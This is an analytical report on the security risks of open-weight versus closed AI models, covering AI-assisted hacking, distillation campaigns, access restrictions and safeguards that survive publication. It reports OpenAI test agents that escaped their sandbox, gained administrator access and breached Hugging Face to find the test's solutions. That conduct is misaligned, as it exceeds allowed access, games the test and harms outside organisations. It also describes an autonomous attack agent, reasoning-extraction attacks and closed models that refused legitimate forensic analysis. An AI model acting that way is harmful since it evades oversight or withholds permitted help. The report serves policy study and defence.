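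In one logged session on 7 May 2026, the agent, working by itself, found 84 installations of a program with a known vulnerability. It tried to exploit one of them and failed because of how the owner had set it up. It then compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which had 25,209 installations visible in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. Its attacks on those three also failed, because the forms that the exploit needed were behind a login. The agent scanned more than 50 further targets without success, and the recovered log ends there.

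All the break-ins that Unit 42 confirmed came from the hacker's manual work. The hacker took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. The manual and automated attacks used different vulnerabilities on different targets, so their results aren't a fair comparison of the hacker and the agent. The record is also incomplete, because the hacker had deleted a list of hosts attacked in bulk and no chat logs survived from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the hacker had apparently also used.

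Unit 42 nevertheless describes the agent as a working autonomous attack capability and says it failed by a narrow margin. Ordinary precautions stopped every attack in the log, though weaker settings would have left an owner vulnerable. The log is mainly evidence that the agent can select targets quickly. Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of that work in minutes.

The hacker in this case did not need open weights. They used DeepSeek through its own paid service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the traffic and closed the account. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it links to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. If so, the important difference was that DeepSeek did not enforce its rules as OpenAI did. If DeepSeek had also refused,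 the hacker could still have turned to a downloaded model.

Other evidence also mostly shows AI speeding up familiar methods. The security company CrowdStrike reaches this conclusion, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*, which also reports that attacks by AI-enabled groups rose 89% in 2025. That figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, including any that would have succeeded without it. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) gives an example of AI speeding up an attack. Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, used generative AI to improve a publicly available exploit for a WordPress plugin so that it could scan for targets on a large scale.

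In August 2026 CrowdStrike reported that investigative leads triggered by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. A lead is something for a security team to look into, so this is clearer evidence of a growing workload than of growing harm. CrowdStrike also found attackers abusing the language models that companies provide for their own use, including one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Attackers who can use a victim's models gain less from a free one.

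A ransomware case shows that autonomous attacks can succeed. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes how agents directed by a human attacker broke through a company's security layers one after another, doing work that would normally take human teams around two weeks. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used frontier models and agent software built for attacks. The attacker had reason to exaggerate, and "frontier models" could mean closed ones.

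These findings overturn part of the 2024 assessment, because attackers clearly use AI to find targets and prepare exploits. They support the conclusion that AI in general adds a moderate risk, mainly by increasing the number and speed of attempted attacks. They do not yet show how much of that risk comes from models with downloadable weights, because investigators either could not identify the model or found that the attacker had used one through a service.

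### Biology and the limits of one trial

Many people worry that a novice could use a model to produce a dangerous pathogen as a biological weapon. Information already on the internet is part of the existing risk, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over web search in getting the information needed for an attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that stronger defences may come after somebody has it. A better test would therefore measure whether a model helps people do the laboratory work.

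Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 novices. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in skill or motivation between the groups, an advantage that none of the cyber evidence has.

The percentages correspond to four of 77 people with a model and five of 76 without one. The trial gives no sign that models helped novices finish, but it had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a success rate 9 percentage points lower with a model to one 6 points higher. That range includes an increase from 6.6% to 12%, which would nearly double novices' success rate.

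The trial also used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Its result is evidence against a large effect from those older models on beginners, but it cannot be generalized to newer models or to trained biologists. The trial compared having a model with having none, so it did not test whether open weights add to the risk from closed models.

### The Hugging Face breach

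The best-documented break-in by AI agents began at OpenAI, a developer of closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, in which agents have to find and exploit vulnerabilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it took most of the actions that followed. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its commercial service so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages.

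OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces earlier trouble with Artifactory to May, when agents began leaving each other messages there. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the program. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Artifactory went down on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were using another flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

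According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, after most of the warnings.

The agents reasoned that Hugging Face was likely to have the test's solutions. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. On Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset built to exploit the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. It made the software reveal secret keys, and a related trick then made the software run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours after running code on one of Hugging Face's machines, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are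 groups of machines managed together.

The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. Their access to customer content was more limited. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which lists five customer datasets that the agents reached, all apparently connected with the test or a related one. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

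OpenAI first announced that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face found that network restrictions had kept the models out of the main production database, but that they had reached an internal database belonging to the dataset service. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

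Anyone who downloads models from the site needs to know whether the agents altered them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host there. It also says the company verified that its own published software was clean. A search that finds no tampering is somewhat weaker evidence than a check of every model file against a trusted copy, but the later reconstruction reached the same result.

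On 13 July the agents changed a private repository of Hugging Face's own source code and opened a draft request to merge the change. This started the site's automated build system, which ran a small program that contacted the agents. The request was never merged, so the change didn't reach the live site. Agents also used public datasets on the site to pass commands and store stolen data, but this didn't alter other people's models.

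Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model, which its monitoring system uses to sort through security signals. A combination of these signals exposed the attack. The company first tried to analyse the attackers' log with closed models, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

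Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The open-weight model helped to reconstruct the timeline, decipher most of the encrypted code and work out which credentials the agents had touched. According to Hugging Face, the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from passing through another company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it, though it adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

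When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it suspected that the attack had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. The attack therefore adds nothing to the evidence of harm from open weights so far, but it does show what a downloadable model of similar ability could attempt if somebody ran it without supervision. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 gave defenders a clear marginal benefit, because it did the work that the closed models had refused. It helped Hugging Face understand the damage and clean up sooner after the break-in, but it did not keep the agents out.

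### Which side gains more

Cheap models change which attacks are worth attempting. An attack that brings in *V* with probability *p* is profitable on average if each attempt costs less than *pV*. Suppose a successful attack brings in $5,000, a figure invented for illustration. At $85 an attempt, roughly the price of a long run with one of Anthropic's Opus models in the British tests, the attacker needs to succeed about once in 59 attempts to break even. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19, the attacker needs to succeed only about once in 4,200 attempts.

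A weaker model succeeds less often, and the attacker also risks arrest and has other expenses, such as rented machines. Still, by this calculation, attempts could multiply even while most fail, and small organisations that were once not worth attacking might become targets.

Cheap models also help defenders. A software maintainer can search a program for vulnerabilities as cheaply as an attacker can, and one repair can protect every user. But each user has to install the repair, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. According to NTD, CrowdStrike found that some groups try to attack in the short period between disclosure and patching.

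An organisation is exposed for the time it takes to patch minus the time attackers need to build an exploit. Suppose AI cuts the attackers' time from ten days to one (again an invented figure). A company that patches in two days goes from no exposure to one day, and one that patches in 30 days goes from 20 days to 29. Finding flaws faster does little for the slower company if its delay comes from installing patches.

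Detection also depends on the defender's resources. NTD describes a case in which a group called Warp Panda kept its access to a victim's network for 22 months. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but it had its own AI monitoring, outside forensic specialists and enough hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2. A reader commenting on the company's disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for organisations with less equipment, a question that matters a great deal to most companies. Developers' gated programmes for verified defenders can help with models' refusals, but only for the defenders they admit.

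The evidence so far suggests that well-equipped defenders can keep up and that attackers gain against slow ones. Counts of attacks can't confirm this, because failed attempts could double without doing much harm. A better measure would be successful break-ins per thousand organisations before and after the release of a capable open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, with separate figures for organisations that patch quickly and those that patch slowly. A lasting rise in both groups, beyond what better reporting could explain, would show that attackers had gained more than defenders, while a fall in both would suggest that defenders had gained more. If break-ins rose only among the slow patchers, helping them with updates and monitoring would address the problem more directly than restricting model weights.

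To attribute a rise to open weights, investigators would also have to identify which models the attackers used. The most informative cases would be attackers who switched to models on their own machines after closed providers banned them. If they kept breaking in as often as before, the bans would have done little to protect anyone. A drop in their success rate would mean that the controls on closed models were protecting people, at least until a better open-weight model arrived.

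## Restricting access to a closed model

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to decide who may use the model and for what. Because it runs the service, it can check its customers, limit their usage and block them at any time. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists these powers among the benefits of hosted access.

### From filters to no release

The main choices, from loosest to tightest, are these:

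| Choice | Example | What the developer needs | Who loses out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General release with filters | Claude Fable 5.1 | Filters on every request, monitoring, staff to review bans and appeals | People whose honest requests look like misuse |
| Verified users | GPT-6 Cyber | Checks on identity, employer and purpose, plus logs of what users do | People without a recognised employer, and customers who can't let a provider keep logs |
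| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | Staff to choose, contract with and support each partner | Everyone without an invitation |
| No release | OpenAI's internal research model in the Hugging Face breach | Security and supervision inside the company | All outsiders |

Filters take little computing power to run. They rely on classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that uses very little computing power monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computing power required and refuses far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor.

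Filters work badly when the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them to keep known biological weapons away from novices. Filters cannot reliably detect what an expert intends to do with an answer. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

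Verification lets a developer judge the person as well as the request. A security tester might have to show who employs them and that they have permission to attack the system. This is harder for a student or an independent researcher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports tighter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. The checks therefore also affect many of the small users those routes are meant to help.

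A developer can also sell one model at two levels of access. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, which has strong filters against hacking requests, while only approved users can use Mythos. Similarly, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This saves the cost of training a weaker public model, but anyone who defeats the public version's safeguards can use the model's full abilities.

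Keeping a model inside the company does not fully contain it either. An internal research model that OpenAI had never sold carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The developer's own staff and agents still use an unreleased model, so a mistake in their set-up can harm outsiders.

Some restrictions depend on where customers are or who owns them. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Enforcing this ban requires checking customers' location and ownership, and it also shuts out harmless users. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts on its service that were linked to institutions of hostile states. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a ban that kept them all out would have blocked mostly harmless work.

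Other restrictions depend on the subject of the work. Anthropic limits Fable's help with building frontier language models. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that such work cannot be clearly separated from other AI research, including much safety research.

### Resold accounts and stolen keys

People blocked by a developer often buy access from a reseller. A reseller known as a "transfer station" holds many accounts, forwards its customers' requests to a closed model and hides where they came from. Its operators open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program send requests. Anthropic's February report describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

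One reseller that Anthropic caught exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research at a state-linked laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

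Providers look for accounts whose activity doesn't look human. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs from a US government advisory, including activity at all hours without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and sudden changes in identifying data. Such activity can be easy to see. At its peak, Alibaba's largest known campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night.

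Legitimate companies that process documents overnight also send requests without breaks, so providers look for links between accounts too, such as shared payment methods and requests that start and stop together. A stolen key is harder to spot when the thief's requests resemble the owner's, because the account belongs to a real customer and already has a normal history.

### Misuse by approved users

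An approved user has already passed the identity checks, so the provider has to detect misuse by comparing what the user does with what they have permission to do, which requires logs. Some customers have agreements that the provider will not keep records of their requests, and Anthropic found researchers abusing such agreements. It now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biological capabilities safely. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules may have to choose between privacy and access.

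Logs can also be misleading. One researcher, using an ordinary account, had Claude help write progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague. A reviewer who saw only the finished reports would have learned little from them.

There is little public evidence on how often approved users break the rules. Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes no misuse of a Mythos model. However, Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, and few people had access to Mythos.

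### Theft of weights

Someone who steals the weights no longer needs an account, and the provider's filters and monitoring stop working on the stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
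4. The most capable state hacking agencies, in their ordinary operations.
5. The same agencies, in their highest-priority operations.

A developer at the second level could keep out common criminals and still lose its weights to one bribed employee. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls that protect its weights. A developer can also slow the theft of a large model by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold it. Copying out a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second and two weeks at 10 megabits per second. Ordinary answers are short pieces of text, so a steady outward flow of that size should stand out.

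CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China. It also describes North Korean operatives who use false identities to get remote jobs at such companies, so the insider risk is real. CrowdStrike accuses China of stealing AI capabilities in its headline, but the announcement describes no case of stolen model weights.

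### How distillation works

A developer can distil a stronger model (the teacher) by training another model (the student) to imitate its answers, or by using the teacher to grade the student's answers and rewarding the student for high grades. The teacher can also generate new training tasks. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

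The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, before it answers. A trace shows how the model broke the problem into parts and corrected its mistakes, while the final answer shows only the result. Developers of closed models therefore hide or summarise these traces. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

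In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns focused on coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic noticed tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, each harmless-looking on its own, arriving through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

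Anthropic says it linked the traffic to each company through IP addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other providers. Some of Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers. The last column is calculated from them:

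| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

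According to Anthropic, these counts include some requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. The two companies secretly forwarded the requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning that it had already collected. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so counts of suspicious accounts would miss some of what it obtained.

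### The accusations and the replies

The American government has backed the companies' claims. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale in a White House memo of 23 April, and promised to work with American companies to identify the campaigns (PBS News, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the memo needs specific ways to hold the culprits accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill in Congress that would authorise sanctions.

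In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. At least one of their claims can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1.

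The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In October Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. China rejected the White House memo's allegations, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the distillation accusation as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress with open models.

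The accused companies' silence does not confirm Anthropic's claims, and Anthropic competes with them. The claims are detailed enough to take seriously, but an outsider would need the account records to check who sent the requests. Measuring how much the requests improved any particular model would be even harder.

### What transfers to the student

A student model learns what appears in the teacher's outputs, such as how to plan a program or recover from an error. It does not acquire the filters around a closed model, and it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its own developer trains it to or the collected outputs include enough refusals.

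Sources differ on how much of a model's ability distillation can copy. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Kratsios's memo warned of products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That wording allows that a student model may be weaker than its scores suggest. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that its own research found large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its September report gives no measurements for either claim.

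Kimi K3 is a useful test of these ideas because it did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits. The American agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train it. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot collected mostly general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, K3 would have learned little about exploits from Claude. The British and American evaluators switched those filters off, which a distiller can't do.

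The later history of GLM-5.3 fits this explanation. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai built hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American developer's best model. That could help explain the model's jump on ExploitBench, though nobody has separated the effect of distillation from that of the rest of its later training.

Some evidence also counts against the explanation. If Anthropic is right that reasoning gains spread to other subjects, K3 should have become better at exploits even without hacking examples. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, although its developer has also been accused of distillation. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on security than on programming. A proper test would train two copies of one base model on equal amounts of a teacher model's output, with hacking tasks in only one set, and compare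 the exploits they write. Until someone publishes such a test, The Decoder's explanation is plausible but unproven.

### What 16 million exchanges cost

The list price of a distillation campaign is the number of exchanges multiplied by the price of the text in each one. Solaiman and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price in early 2025 as $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. Anthropic did not publish the average length of an exchange. Suppose it was 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Each exchange would then cost $0.003 + $0.030 = $0.033, and 16 million would cost $528,000. Coding sessions can be much longer, so the table also prices a longer exchange:

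| Assumed length of an exchange | 16 million exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| 20,000 tokens in, 5,000 out | $2.2 million | $20 million |

The real bill was probably lower where operators shared discounted subscriptions or paid with stolen cards.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The $528,000 is about half of 1% of that, but this comparison understates the full cost of distillation. The student's developer still has to train or obtain a capable base model and pay for the computing power to train it further on the collected answers.

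It makes more sense to compare the bill with the cost of getting similar training data another way. At $10 each, an invented price that is probably low for difficult programming work, 16 million answers written by experts would cost $160 million. Distillation at the shorter length would then cost about 1/300 as much.

The American agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. At the Sonnet price, ten billion tokens of output cost $150,000, which would add less than 3% to DeepSeek's total. The agencies' objection matters much more if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without an American model.

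### Countermeasures and their side effects

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, claims that new measures cut distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that API accounts opened since 31 August can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Editing those parts is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic also uses two classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and it links suspicious accounts so that it can ban whole networks, sometimes in under two hours.

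Anthropic measured the 90 to 99% figure on its own platform, without an independent audit. The figure counts reasoning tokens, and a distiller can still learn from final answers and finished code, or collect reasoning from other providers. If a campaign of Alibaba's size shrank by 90%, about 15 million exchanges would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic counted for all three companies in February. Anthropic expects a lasting contest and has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

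The restrictions also burden honest users. Some developers had to update software that relied on the old behaviour. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, which makes repeated probing expensive, but customers whose legitimate requests are blocked can also be charged without getting an answer. Anthropic says the relevant filters block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

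Even a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of honest requests can make many mistakes if distillation is rare. If one request in 10,000 came from a distiller and the filter caught them all, it would also block about ten honest requests for every distiller's request. If one request in 100 came from a distiller, about nine in ten blocks would be correct. Anthropic does not publish what share of its traffic comes from distillers. A provider therefore needs evidence from many requests before it bans an account.

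The American agencies also recommend measures that suspects won't notice. A provider can reduce the depth of the reasoning it shows, vary its style, or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. These measures make the collected data worse and give the distiller no clear sign that it needs new accounts. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why. Independent evaluators are especially at risk because they send thousands of similar questions through automated accounts. They could publish scores for a weaker model than the one they meant to test.

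### Weighing the benefits of a gate

Restricting access gives defenders time to prepare. No open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for nearly five months, while Anthropic's partners could use it to find and repair vulnerabilities. Tight restrictions also seem to have kept distillers away from the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and it says Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking abilities after the filters spoiled its results.

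Z.ai then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because, Anthropic says, Z.ai's employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. One developer's access restrictions are much less useful when a comparable model is easier to reach. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want shared standards, although these would burden new competitors more than large companies that already have verification staff.

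Access restrictions favour established companies in other ways too. The developer can use its best model for its own work, and its chosen partners get better tools than their competitors. Small software maintainers and companies in excluded countries have to wait, even when millions of people depend on their programs. Some defenders will use open-weight models instead of waiting. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems, and other defenders who get used to open-weight models may not return. The closed provider can no longer see what users do once they leave.

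Patching records would be the most useful evidence for settling the argument over restricted access. Partners could report how many serious vulnerabilities they found with a restricted model, and how many affected computers were patched before an open-weight model could exploit the same kind of flaw. If most were patched in time, the delay improved security; if not, restricting access mainly gave the partners a private advantage.

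Developers could also publish how many qualified defenders applied for access, how many they accepted and how long the decisions took, by country and size of organisation. Researchers could survey rejected applicants to find out how many moved to open-weight models and whether they could do the same work with them. High acceptance rates among small organisations would weaken the claim that restricting access protects incumbents. If developers turned away many capable defenders who then did just as well with open-weight models, the restriction would have delayed those defenders without keeping the capability scarce.

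## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A developer that gives too many people access to a closed model can restrict access the next day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot undo that release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and lists 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer.

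After publication, the developer can't see what people do with their copies, ban those who misuse them, repair the copies or take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, calls publication "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to wait, although researchers and companies go without the model in the meantime.

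### Safeguards that survive publication

The table shows what happens to each safeguard when people run their own copy of a model.

| Safeguard | After publication |
| --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | No longer apply, because users need no account |
| Labels that mark output as AI-made | Users can leave them out or remove them |
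| Trained refusals | Come with the weights, but modification easily reverses them |
| Licence terms against misuse | Still apply, but are hard to enforce |
| Training against tampering | Resists small amounts of modification |
| Filtering of training data | Lasts longest, though users can supply the missing information |

Hosts can still filter requests and ban customers, but the developer can't make every host do so. Licences have similar limits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence explicitly forbade such use.

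Security researcher Justin Cappos told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for filters and close to fair for refusals, but too sweeping for the safeguards in the last two rows of the table, which change the information stored in the model or how easily others can retrain it.

### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal dangerous information it never learned, so developers can try removing that information from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of them first removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed documents with at least two of them to a small classifier that judged the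 content. More than 90% of documents didn't need to go to the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer without the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

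O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, whereas earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that uses later training to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

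Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use the information as well as an unfiltered model could. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

How much this weakness matters depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could just read the documents. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that human experts search a subject better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. A model that has documents on a subject but little knowledge of it might then still be worse than a knowledgeable model, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

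An attack of ten thousand steps also takes few resources. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $136 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, because the biology collection they used belongs to a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. They don't know how much of that work an attacker could skip.

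OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Yet after OpenAI trained away the refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving. This may be because a model can still learn a subject from half as many documents, while *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all of them. Model size may also matter. The *Deep Ignorance* models have less than a hundredth of the parameters of GLM-5.2, and nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filtering because they learn more from each document.

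Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It works poorly on narrow scientific topics, and on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. Whether it works for hacking is an open question, because the material that teaches a model to attack a program also teaches it to defend one.

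### Training against tampering

Developers can also try to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore harmful behaviour. Designers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same models, even the most resistant withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Models that hold out longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

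*A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six such defences and found that they weaken as training continues. The developer has to choose a defence before publishing the weights, and the attacker then decides how long to train. A test that stops at 500 steps therefore shows little about how well a defence would withstand 5,000.

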